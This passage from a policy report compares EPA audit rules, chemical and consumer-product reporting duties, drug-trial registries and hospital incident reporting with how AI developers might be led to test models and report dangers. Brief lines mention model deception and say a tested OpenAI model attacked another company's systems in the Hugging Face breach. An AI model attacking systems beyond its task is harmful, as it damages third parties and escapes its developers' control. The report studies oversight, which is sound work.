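EPA found more encouraging results among companies that had used its policy. According to Stoner and Gibson, managers at 43% of the facilities had introduced a system for complying with environmental law, and managers at 24% had started training employees. But all of these facilities had chosen to come forward, and they may already have been planning the improvements. EPA's satisfaction survey has the same weakness. Of the 252 companies asked, only 50 replied, and 44 of those said they would use the policy again.

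### What companies disclosed

By July 1999, the Audit Policy had led about 485 companies and other organizations to report violations at more than 1,900 facilities. EPA presented these totals as evidence of success, but they show little about how serious the violations were.

Pfaff and Sanchirico examined 137 cases EPA handled under its Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999, involving about 3,400 violations. They compared these with violations EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years. More than 90% of the violations in the Audit Policy cases were failures to report something or keep records, compared with 17% in the ordinary cases. Companies rarely disclosed actual emissions.

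A missing report can be serious if it leaves firefighters not knowing what is stored in a burning building, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines to gauge how serious the violations were. Before any discount, the average fine per violation was $5,674 in the Audit Policy cases, $17,800 in ordinary cases that EPA decided itself and $527,236 in cases that went to court. The gap remained for most types of violation when they compared fines under the same section of the same law.

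The structure of the discount may explain part of this pattern. Let F be the full fine, x the share of it that EPA will waive, and p the chance that EPA would discover the violation without the company's help. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), and one that stays silent expects to pay pF. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

x > 1 − p

Whether a company should report depends on the composition of the fine, not its size. In GTE's case, x was about 98%, so reporting made sense if the company thought it had more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. If a factory saved a lot of money by not installing a filter, and those savings make up half its fine, it should report only if it thinks EPA has more than a 50% chance of finding out. Paperwork violations save companies little money, so EPA waives nearly all of the fine when companies report them.

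A delayed launch would affect an AI developer much as the economic-benefit part of the fine affects a polluter, so a similar discount might lead developers to report small problems but few dangerous models.

Pfaff and Sanchirico give other possible explanations. Missing reports may be cheaper to find than leaks. Companies may also be confessing to minor violations as a distraction, as the two had earlier warned they might. The available data could not distinguish between these explanations.

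The figures are also a poor measure of how much auditing took place. A company that finds a leak, repairs it and tells nobody doesn't appear in EPA's records, although the public benefits from the repair. Serious violations may be missing because companies didn't look for them, fixed them quietly, or found them and did nothing.

Later evidence confirms the pattern but does not establish its causes. Researchers compared the 551 companies that used the policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 chosen at random from those EPA had caught violating environmental law in the same period. The companies that used the policy were more likely to be large, and their violations more often concerned reporting than emissions or permits. The researchers found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions had made companies more likely to come forward. But the companies EPA had caught had probably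 received more than their share of inspections, which could have hidden an effect.

EPA's campaigns in particular industries suggest that a specific threat can prompt companies to disclose violations. In 1996, EPA wrote to 22 steel mini-mills in the Midwest, offering lower penalties for violations they disclosed and warning that inspections would begin the next year. Twelve mills disclosed violations. In Missouri, 45 rock-crushing companies came forward during a three-month offer and paid about $20,000 each on average, while the last company to settle after ignoring the offer paid about $400,000. A similar letter to around 1,000 chemical facilities in 1998 brought in only about 45 disclosures, although many of these covered several facilities. EPA had no comparison groups, so it is unknown how many companies would have come forward anyway.

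One company's disclosure also affected its competitors. GTE's report alerted EPA to problems throughout the telephone industry, and ten other companies then settled about 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities. Similarly, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, though no regulator was involved.

### Whether pollution fell

A rule can improve the environment even if companies disclose only trivial violations, as long as it leads them to find and fix serious ones. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, looks for this effect at about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large quantities of hazardous waste between 1992 and 2001. The study measures whether inspectors found at least one violation at a facility in a given year. Inspectors visit some facilities more often than others, so Stafford estimates the chance of an inspection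 and the chance of a violation together.

The table gives the estimates for a typical facility in New York as each rule is added to the ones above it.

| Rules in force | Chance of an inspection | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| Federal Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| State audit privilege | 28% | 15% |
| State immunity | 32% | 16% |
| State self-policing law | 22% | 12% |

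The federal result is weaker than it appears. The policy had a statistically significant overall effect on violations in only two of EPA's ten regions, and those two effects went in opposite directions. The policy also took effect everywhere at once, and Guerrero and Innes point out that Stafford did not control for changes over time. Anything else that improved compliance in the late 1990s could therefore look like an effect of the policy.

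The state results are more persuasive because states adopted their laws at different times, and some never did. Violations became less likely under audit privilege even though inspections became less frequent. Stafford suggests that companies were finding and fixing problems before they turned into violations. But inspectors who can't read a company's audit reports may miss some violations, so a privilege could reduce the number they find without reducing the true number. The situation in the last row of the table is also rare, since only two states combined a self-policing law with privilege or immunity.

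Guerrero and Innes use a more direct measure, the quantity of toxic pollution that factories reported releasing. They follow 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, controlling for lasting differences between states and industries and for nationwide changes from year to year. They find that audit privilege reduced emissions by about 16% of the average in one model and about 8% in a second model that accounts for the previous year's emissions. Complete immunity increased emissions by about 12% in the first model and 4.5% in the second. Self-policing laws limited to small businesses reduced them by roughly 9% to 11%.

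Guerrero and Innes expected this difference. Both kinds of protection encourage companies to look for violations, but complete immunity also makes violations less costly. Most states with immunity also had a privilege, and adding the two estimates together leaves emissions about 4% lower than with neither protection. That would mean immunity cancelled most of the privilege's benefit. State inspections also fell with privilege and rose with complete immunity, which suggests that immunity didn't save the government work.

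These estimates depend on separating the effects of privilege from those of immunity, which is difficult because few states had only one of them. It helps that a few states passed the two at different times. States may also have adopted the laws for reasons connected with pollution. Guerrero and Innes reply that each industry in their data produced, on average, less than 0.2% of its state's emissions, too little to have shaped the law by itself. However, industries could still have influenced the law by lobbying together.

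Another weakness of the data is that factories supply the figures themselves. Failure to file these emissions reports was one of the most common violations companies disclosed under the Audit Policy. When an audit uncovers an unreported release, recorded pollution rises even though actual pollution hasn't changed. If immunity encouraged such corrections, some of the increase that Guerrero and Innes attribute to immunity could reflect better reporting.

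These results are also hard to reconcile with the survey. If privilege didn't lead noticeably more factories to audit, it is unclear how it could have cut emissions by 8% or more. Factories that already audited may have started doing so more thoroughly, which the survey's percentages would not have captured. The effect may have taken longer to appear, since the survey was published in 1998 and the emissions data continue to 2003. Or the emissions estimates may reflect something else that changed in those states. Neither Stafford nor Guerrero and Innes could observe the audits, so it remains a plausible guess that privilege led factories to search more carefully and that this reduced pollution.

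The contrast between partial and complete relief is the more reliable result for someone drafting a protection. Both studies associate privilege and conditional penalty reductions with better outcomes, and both find that adding complete immunity to a privilege makes outcomes worse, although only by one percentage point in Stafford's estimates.

### The rules today

The Audit Policy remains in force, and EPA now requires companies to submit most disclosures through an online system that can process routine cases automatically. According to Mondaq's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, the policy's text dates from 2000, but the agency updated its guidance in 2021. The law firm Goldberg Segalla, citing that guidance, reports that about 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020.

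Many states also still have audit laws. Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits* says their coverage varies widely and that they typically provide no immunity from federal enforcement. In January 2021, EPA was still directing companies to a list of state laws from May 2015, so current totals are uncertain and the numbers from Guerrero and Innes may no longer hold.

Enforcement has changed more than the written rules. On December 5, 2025, a senior EPA official told enforcement staff in a memo to put "compliance first", which means getting companies to obey the law as quickly and cheaply as possible. The memo promotes programs that let companies find and fix their own violations. It also suspends the use in settlements of outside audits and stronger public reporting of compliance data, according to Mondaq's *EPA Enforcement In 2026 Expected To Be Heavily Influenced By Pritzlaff Memo*. About six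 months later, Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* still advised companies not to assume the risk of enforcement was gone.

Aldhous (2026) reports in *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* that critics see a broader EPA retreat from protecting air and water and fear it will do lasting damage to public health.

Companies risk less by admitting violations when the regulator is lenient, and lawyers have been encouraging clients to come forward while the leniency lasts. But it also reduces the risk of staying silent. Most managers in the 1998 survey audited partly to find problems before an inspector did, and a company that no longer expects an inspection has less reason to look for problems and less to gain from a reduced fine.

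## Chemicals, consumer products and drug trials

AI developers, like makers of chemicals, household goods and medicines, have to find out whether their products are dangerous, whereas a company that audits its own factories checks them against limits the law already sets. In those three industries, most of the evidence about danger comes from the maker, but how US law treats a maker that didn't look for danger varies greatly from one industry to the next.

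### The duty to report chemical risks

Congress wrote section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 out of concern that manufacturers had been slow to share bad news about their chemicals. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

Under section 8(e), a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must inform EPA immediately if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. This duty applies only once the company has the information, so a company that has never tested a chemical may have nothing to report.

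EPA applies a low standard of proof. Its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) lists results that companies should consider reporting without further evaluation, such as a significant increase in tumors in an animal study. Some companies had been weighing such results against other evidence and wrongly dismissing them. This standard leaves a chemical company less room for judgment than an AI developer has when it decides whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." But it also gives companies another reason not to commission a study, because any given study is more likely to produce something reportable.

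The Act requires very little testing. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a 2005 report from Congress's audit office, explains that companies did not have to test a new chemical before EPA reviewed it unless EPA had issued a specific rule, and they generally didn't test voluntarily. EPA instead estimated toxicity from chemicals with a similar structure, using models that were not always accurate.

EPA made little use of its power to demand tests. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) cites an earlier GAO audit that found EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals by 1989. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) reports that the Act also set such high legal standards for restricting chemicals that they usually discouraged the agency from doing so.

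In 2016, Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests. However, *The Toxic Substances Control Act Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, explains that a company must still hand over the health and safety data it has on a new chemical but does not have to generate more.

### How ignorance came to pay

In 1984 the National Research Council, a scientific body that advises the US government, estimated how much was known about the toxicity of different kinds of products. Wagner reproduces its figures.

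| Category | Number of substances | No toxicity information | Enough for a full health assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 25% | 18% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 3,350 | 38% | 10% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% | 5% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% | 2% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 78% | 0% |
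| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 76% | 0% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 21,752 | 82% | 0% |

Part of the explanation is commercial. Lyndon (1989), in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity*, points out that toxicity data describe a product's bad features, which may put customers off. Wagner adds that a cancer can take decades to appear and customers can rarely trace it to a manufacturer, so a tested product sells no better than an untested one. By 1996, testing whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million, and competitors selling the same chemical could use the results for free.

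Both legal scholars argue that regulation could further discourage manufacturers from looking for harm. A manufacturer that reported a worrying result could expect the EPA to demand more tests or begin long proceedings on whether to restrict the product, while one that truthfully reported knowing of no harm would probably hear nothing more.

Wagner mainly criticizes the courts. People who claim that a chemical gave them cancer must present scientific evidence that it can cause the disease. If the manufacturer has done no research, such evidence usually doesn't exist, because victims can't afford to produce it and government laboratories test few chemicals. (By 1987 they had run animal cancer studies on only 308 substances.) The manufacturer's ignorance therefore protects it from successful lawsuits.

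A manufacturer that does test gets much less reliable protection. Some courts excuse a company for dangers that the best available science could not have revealed, but others don't, and the plaintiff typically chooses where to sue. If a jury decides that the company's testing fell even slightly short of the best available, the company loses this defense, and the plaintiff can use the company's test results against it.

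This complicates one of the remedies in the worked example, which was to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Liability encourages testing only if victims can prove their case without the developer's tests. If they can't, larger awards give developers more reason not to test. Wagner criticizes Shavell for overlooking this in an earlier article arguing that strict liability would lead companies to learn the right amount about their risks. Wagner accepts that the problem is smaller for injuries that appear immediately and for rare diseases that point to a single cause.

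*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes changing liability so that companies must rigorously investigate questions they have deliberately left unanswered. The proposal builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which uses a lawsuit to produce the missing research.

The 1984 figures fit this account but don't prove it. Companies had tested chemicals that sold in huge quantities no more often than those that sold in small ones. If the cost of testing had been the only obstacle, they should have tested the big sellers more often, since a $3 million study is a minor expense for a product with enormous sales. This supports the view that companies gained very little from a clean result. The figures don't show how much of the shortage of testing was due to section 8(e), the courts, or managers who assumed that a familiar chemical was safe.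 Wagner claims only that reporting duties, at the very least, do not encourage toxicity research on a large share of chemicals.

In 1998 EPA still found no toxicity information for 43% of high-volume chemicals and a full set of basic information for only 7%, according to *Closing Data Gaps*, a paper from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. That same year EPA, two industry associations and an environmental group started a voluntary program to collect basic data. By June 2007 companies had sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals through the program or similar international efforts. It probably helped that EPA could name the missing information for each chemical, because it is harder for a company to ignore a published list of tests it hasn't done than to keep quiet about a result nobody knows exists.

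### What companies already had in their files

Chemical companies had also failed to report some of the tests they had run. By 1990 some were complaining that EPA's high fines for late reporting discouraged companies from auditing old studies. EPA denied having changed the rules, but in February 1991 it offered companies a one-time deal, the Compliance Audit Program.

A company that joined had to search its files for studies it should have reported. It paid $15,000 for each study that involved effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA settled all civil and administrative claims over the late reporting of those studies. EPA (1991) later loosened the timetable for companies with many records and urged them to send in studies as they found them.

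This was a little less lenient than an amnesty, though people often call it one. The companies paid penalties, and each study they handed in counted as a previous violation if they broke section 8(e) again. EPA also reserved the right to impose ordinary penalties for any reportable study that a company left out, and warned companies outside the program that it intended to pursue violations actively.

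The terms addressed the complaint about auditing, because a company could estimate the most it would pay before it started reviewing its files. It reached the $1 million limit after reporting 167 ordinary studies, and further studies did not increase what it paid. The companies with the most unreported studies therefore had the least reason to hold any back.

Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. EPA says it had settled with 123 companies by 1996, an average of roughly 80 or more studies each. For comparison, the agency has received a little over 20,000 substantial-risk reports since 1977, according to the EPA Alumni Association.

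All these studies are evidence of under-reporting of tests that had already been run. They also count against the simplest version of the discovery disincentive. Section 8(e) had been in force for about 14 years, yet chemical companies had still commissioned thousands of studies of their products, perhaps to protect their workers or to satisfy customers and foreign regulators.

The total probably exaggerates how much the companies had deliberately hidden. A cautious lawyer would have submitted every doubtful study, since submitting one cost at most $15,000 and leaving one out could cost far more. Some companies may also have honestly misread EPA's standard for what to report.

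The program could recover only existing studies. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979, and the Research Council found no toxicity information for roughly four-fifths of those that were largely unregulated. The industry was both hiding results and failing to test. Tougher enforcement of reporting would have produced no information about chemicals that had never been studied, and it might have discouraged companies from starting new studies. A drafter who saw only the 10,000 studies might overlook this and recommend tougher enforcement anyway.

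### Consumer products and the company that didn't follow up

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act resembles section 8(e). It requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. But the Commission takes a different view of when a company has the information.

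The Commission's regulations treat a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking the complaints it received with due care, including anything a reasonably quick investigation would have revealed (constructive knowledge). The Act defines a "knowing" violation in a similar way, so a company can face a fine for failing to report something it should have discovered but didn't.

The regulations also limit how long a company can investigate before reporting. A company has 24 hours to report once it has reportable information. If it is unsure whether information is reportable, it may investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days. The Commission assumes that information reaches the executive responsible for reporting within five working days of reaching an employee who could understand its importance.

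Suppose two companies each receive a letter about a heater that caught fire. One takes a heater apart, finds a wiring defect on the eighth working day, and must report it at once. The other files the letter away and saves the price of an inspection. Within a few days of the first company's discovery, the Commission will treat the second as knowing about the defect too, and the second company will be breaking the law if it hasn't reported it.

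According to the Commission, Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 of people, pets and objects being pulled under the back of its Tread+ treadmill. By the time Peloton reported the problem, it had received more than 150 such reports, which included the death of a child and 13 injuries. It recalled the treadmill in May 2021 and agreed in January 2023 to pay a civil penalty of $19.065 million, partly for distributing some of the machines after the recall.

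Peloton is mainly an example of slow reporting, since it already had the complaints. But constructive knowledge matters in a case like this, because the Commission doesn't have to prove that an executive read the complaints and recognized a defect.

The rule works only after somebody has complained. A heater fire leads to a complaint, but a plastic that causes cancer after 20 years doesn't, so the company has no complaint to investigate. The Act doesn't make up for this by requiring safety tests for most household goods. The main exception is children's products, which since 2008 manufacturers have had to send to an independent laboratory recognized by the Commission, where samples are checked against its safety rules.

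### Why drug companies test before they sell

The US requires a minimum amount of testing for new drugs, and a company that doesn't meet it can't sell the drug there. Since 1938, the law has required evidence that a drug is safe, and since 1962 it has also required substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the evidence is good enough.

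This penalty is large enough to outweigh the discovery disincentive. In the worked example, a reporting duty made a thorough test worth −8 to the developer. If selling the product is worth 100 and nobody may sell it without a clean test, not testing earns nothing, while testing is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 68. The developer tests even though a bad result would cost it 50, because it can't sell the product without testing.

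A company would still prefer an easy test, so the FDA also supervises the testing. A company must submit its plans before giving an experimental drug to people, and the FDA can stop a trial it considers unsafe. When the company applies for approval, it must submit full reports of its studies, including those that went badly.

The National Research Council's figures suggest that compulsory testing increases the amount of toxicity information available. A quarter of drug ingredients had no such information, compared with more than three-quarters of ordinary chemicals. Some of that gap must have other causes, because cosmetic ingredients also had toxicity information more often than ordinary chemicals, even though most of them needed no approval before sale. Companies may take more care with products that people put on their skin.

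Even for drugs, the Council had enough information for a full health assessment of only 18%. It blamed most of the gaps in its survey on companies not doing required tests rather than doing them badly. A minimum testing requirement works only as well as the regulator enforces it. It is also slow and expensive. Wagner cites an estimate from the 1990s that developing a new drug cost $231 million on average and took 10 to 12 years, during which patients who might benefit have to wait.

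### The trials that companies can choose not to run

Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others. A manufacturer can therefore earn money from children's prescriptions for a drug approved only for adults, without any trial in children. A new trial might increase those sales, but it might also reveal that the drug doesn't work in children or harms them. When the trial is optional, that risk gives the manufacturer a reason not to run it.

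A company can run a trial and hide a bad result. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant Paxil, alleging that the company had run at least five trials in children and adolescents and published only one. The company settled two months later for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

In 2007 the researchers Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of the company's diabetes drug Avandia, including some from the summaries in its online register. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher in patients who took the drug. Sales fell sharply. The public learned about a possible danger, and drug companies saw that outsiders could use results they had been made to publish in ways that hurt sales.

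Congress extended disclosure to the whole drug industry in 2007. Companies must now register most trials, except the earliest small ones, on a public website and post the results there, generally within a year of finishing.

In *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (2009), the economists Matthias Dahm, Paula González and Nicolás Porteiro model how such rules affect whether a company runs a trial. They distinguish a registry, which reveals that a trial exists, from a results database, which reveals what it found. If the registry is compulsory, the database can be voluntary and the public will still learn everything. Doctors who can see that a company ran a trial will take its silence as bad news, just as buyers do when they know a firm has tested its product.

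The drawback is that companies run fewer trials. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a trial costs 10 and has an even chance of success. A good result increases profits by 40, and a bad result reduces them by 30 if doctors learn of it. A company that can hide the whole trial expects to gain 0.5 × 40 − 10 = +10. With a compulsory registry it expects 20 − 15 − 10 = −5, so it doesn't run the trial. (In a full model, doctors would be somewhat suspicious of silence even without a registry, which would reduce the first figure.)

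Dahm and his coauthors conclude that a voluntary results database without a compulsory registry is in principle the better rule, because it discourages fewer trials. Polinsky and Shavell found the same trade-off for ordinary products. But the conclusion depends on doctors correctly guessing which trials companies have run. If they can't, they may not suspect that a company is withholding results, and may prescribe a drug its maker knows is disappointing. The three economists give compulsory registration qualified support in that situation, which seems to describe most busy doctors fairly well.

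Counts of trials show no collapse after the rules changed. Stephan Ehrhardt, Lawrence Appel and Curtis Meinert reported in 2015 that annual registrations of new trials on the US government's website rose from 9,321 in 2006 to 18,400 in 2014, and that registrations of industry-funded trials rose by 43%. However, registrations could have risen even if companies were running no more trials than before, because leading medical journals started refusing to publish unregistered trials in 2005 and the 2007 law added a legal duty to register. There was also no comparison group, and the counts don't separate the trials the FDA demands from the optional ones, which, under the model, should decline most.

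Many organizations also ignored the duty to post results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked more than 4,000 trials whose results were due and reported in 2020 that 41% had met the deadline and 64% had posted results at all. A rule so easily broken probably deters few trials, so the steady numbers are poor evidence that a strictly enforced rule would be harmless.

Since 1997, the FDA has also been able to reward companies for testing drugs in children. A company that runs a trial at the agency's request can earn six extra months of protection from generic competitors, even if the trial shows that the drug doesn't work in children. The reward makes testing more valuable without giving the company a reason to hope for or hide a particular result.

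### What carries over to AI

The consumer product rule could apply to AI incidents with little change. Under a rule like section 15(b), a regulator could ask what a reasonably quick investigation of OpenAI's June 2026 monitoring alert would have revealed, and treat the company as having known it. This would go further than New York's and Illinois's rules, which depend on what a developer has actually learned. It would do little about a developer whose monitoring never raises an alert, just as the Commission can do little about a company that receives no complaints.

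A one-time audit program might also suit AI developers, which keep very large archives of test transcripts. Anthropic and OpenAI searched theirs without any such offer, but under intense publicity. A modest, fixed penalty for old incidents could persuade companies that get less attention to do the same. A regulator would have to limit the offer to one time, since developers that expected another would have a reason to wait for it.

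A public register of planned AI tests is also possible. Outsiders would know which results to ask for, and a developer that published nothing would look as though it were hiding something. In Dahm and his coauthors' model, registering an optional test makes it less attractive to developers, which suggests using the register mainly for tests they must run anyway.

Unlike AI evaluators, toxicologists broadly agree on how to test. In 1984 the National Research Council listed 33 laboratory tests for a chemical's main health risks and said that as few as 11 might be enough for a substance with limited exposure. It also judged that about a third of the existing tests it examined on ordinary chemicals were inadequate. A regulator with such a list can tell a weak test from a thorough one. AI evaluators still disagree about how much elicitation is enough, so a developer could more easily satisfy a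 similar list with a poor test. The results would also go out of date sooner, because a chemical stays the same after testing, while a developer can connect an old model to new tools and change what it can do.

Drug regulators can also keep a product off the market, which explains most of the difference between drug companies' incentives and chemical companies'. California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer, but their AI laws don't require anyone to approve a model before release. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance either. A developer that skips a test in any of these places can therefore sell its model while it waits to see whether a regulator objects.

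Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent some of the dangers AI developers create. An untested drug normally harms nobody while it sits in a laboratory, but the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach attacked another company's systems during a test. OpenAI said it did not intend to release that model.

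## Reporting of medical errors, drug reactions and aviation incidents

Testing before sale can't reveal every danger, so hospitals, drug regulators and aviation authorities also collect reports of what goes wrong in use. Most of these reports start with a nurse, doctor or pilot who noticed something at work. Researchers have measured how much these people leave unreported and asked them why, but comparable evidence is missing for AI developers.

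### Who must report what

US hospitals that treat patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, must "track medical errors and adverse patient events" and analyze their causes. The rule doesn't list the events or prescribe a method. All 189 hospitals that replied to a survey by the US health department's inspector general used incident reporting systems, in which staff describe what went wrong (HHS OIG, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012). These reports normally stay inside the hospital.

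Hospitals must send some information to outsiders. Medicare reduces payments to hospitals that don't report certain infections to a national database. As of October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also required hospitals to report harm to patients, mostly the most serious kinds, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

A US doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient may tell the Food and Drug Administration or the manufacturer, but usually doesn't have to. The manufacturer must pass on what it learns to the agency, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and unexpected. The manufacturer's reports therefore depend heavily on what doctors choose to tell it. Some other countries require doctors to report.

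### How much goes unreported

To find out what harm hospital staff were missing, HHS OIG reviewed patient records instead of relying on staff reports. It took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, and physicians then examined the suspicious cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, ranging from problems that needed brief treatment to deaths.

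HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these events. The systems had captured 40 of the 293 events covered by the replies, which gives a national estimate of 14%. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled someone. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the hospitals answered two years later and may have lost some reports or withheld them for fear of lawsuits.

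State reporting laws had even less effect. They required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events, and hospitals reported three. Most of the unreported events had never entered the hospitals' own systems, so HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* attributes the low reporting mainly to hospitals failing to identify events.

HHS OIG later repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events, and 49% of the events were missing from their systems, down from 86% in 2012. The improvement may be smaller than this suggests, because the hospitals had definitely captured only 94 events (35%), and their answers left it unclear whether they had captured another 16%. Part of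 the improvement may also be due to the later study asking about surveillance systems other than incident reports.

Hospitals also failed to report harm they knew about. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but HHS OIG could confirm reports of only five. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals had misunderstood the rules. One classified an infection as present when the patient arrived, although it had developed more than three days later. Fifteen events are too few for a reliable national rate, and HHS OIG counted an answer of "don't know" as a failure to report.

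Doctors and nurses appear to report an even smaller share of drug reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the number of reactions found through an intensive search, for example of patients' records, with the number reported to an official system. In the median study, 94% of reactions were not reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

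Many of the missing reports probably concerned mild, familiar side effects, from which regulators would have learned little. But in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share of reactions that went unreported was still 85%.

More recent figures vary widely. *Hospital Pharmacists' Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* cites research that puts the unreported share as high as 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada's monitoring program received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. But at one Australian hospital, staff had reported about 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. A single hospital with an interest in the subject may report a much larger share of its cases than a whole country does.

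### What stops people from reporting

Fear of blame or a lawsuit is the cause of underreporting most like the discovery disincentive. People may also fail to report because they lack time, do not realize that an event is reportable, or believe that nobody will act on a report.

In the 2012 hospital study, administrators thought staff had not considered 62% of the events reportable. Staff often assumed that a report was needed only when somebody had made a mistake, and they overlooked common complications. They reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 problems with catheters. Fear of blame doesn't explain this difference well, because a fall can also lead to a lawsuit. Hospitals had trained staff to report falls, and a fall is hard to miss. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague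 would report them.

Administrators gave these explanations, and they may prefer to blame a misunderstanding rather than admit that staff are afraid. Surveys of clinicians are more direct evidence. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why clinicians don't report drug reactions. The table shows how many studies found each reason and the average share of respondents who gave it.

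| Reason for not reporting | Studies, out of 65 | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognizing a reaction, or not knowing what or how to report | 56 | 37.8% |
| Lack of time or motivation, postponing, forgetting | 55 | 33.3% |
| Doubt that anyone can tell whether the drug was responsible | 22 | 34.4% |
| Fear of involvement in a lawsuit | 19 | 19.5% |
| Belief that a single case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 18 | 23.5% |
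| No feedback on earlier reports | 6 | 29.4% |

Some clinicians mention fear of legal action, but more mention ignorance or lack of time. The fear may be more common than the table suggests, because people may not like to admit it and a survey with no question about lawsuits couldn't detect it. Clinicians may also have less to fear from reporting a drug reaction than from reporting a medical error, because a drug can harm a patient even when the doctor prescribed it correctly.

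A more basic weakness of surveys is that people can't explain why they didn't report something they never noticed. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* suggests that this happens. Of the 55 respondents who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have done so if they had recognized one. Of the 77 who had reported reactions at least once, only 39 said they always reported them. The first group may have seen fewer reactions, but some of its members probably overlooked them.

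For hospital errors, a lack of feedback seems to matter more. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006). The most common barrier was a lack of feedback, named by 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses. Staff who think a report will change nothing are often right. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events but changed a policy or practice after only five.

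A promise not to punish people addresses only their fear of punishment. It doesn't save a busy nurse time or help a doctor recognize an unusual drug reaction. Training helps with recognition, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that its effect on reporting fades, so hospitals have to repeat it.

### The Patient Safety Act

Congress nevertheless tried to reduce fear of legal consequences with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act lets a hospital voluntarily send information about errors and near misses to a patient safety organization, an outside body that analyzes the information and advises the hospital on preventing harm. Regulators and health insurers can't serve as these organizations. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) describes what the law protects and how the program has worked.

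The Act protects data and analysis that a hospital prepares for the organization and sends to it. With limited exceptions, courts can't order the hospital to hand over this material, and the hospital must keep it confidential. The protection doesn't cover medical records, billing and discharge information, or other original records.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The patient's lawyer can obtain the chart that shows the dose and question the nurse about it. But if the hospital wrote an analysis of how the mistake happened and sent it to a patient safety organization, the lawyer normally can't get that analysis. As a result, the patient may never learn that the hospital had seen the same mistake five times before.

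Environmental audit privilege also protects a company's internal analysis, and with both privileges it is hard to tell what is protected when another law requires the same information. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court refused to protect incident records that state law required the hospital to keep. In *Daley v. Teruel* (2018), an Illinois appeals court protected a hospital's incident reports because the hospital had prepared them for its patient safety organization. A hospital's lawyers therefore can't always predict whether a report will stay private.

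HHS OIG's interviews suggest that this uncertainty keeps some hospitals out of the program because they don't trust the protection, and that others share less than they could. Some fear that the health department will punish them for what they disclose, even though it receives the data without identifying details. Patient advocates worry, by contrast, that hospitals may send information to an organization solely to keep it from patients and their families.

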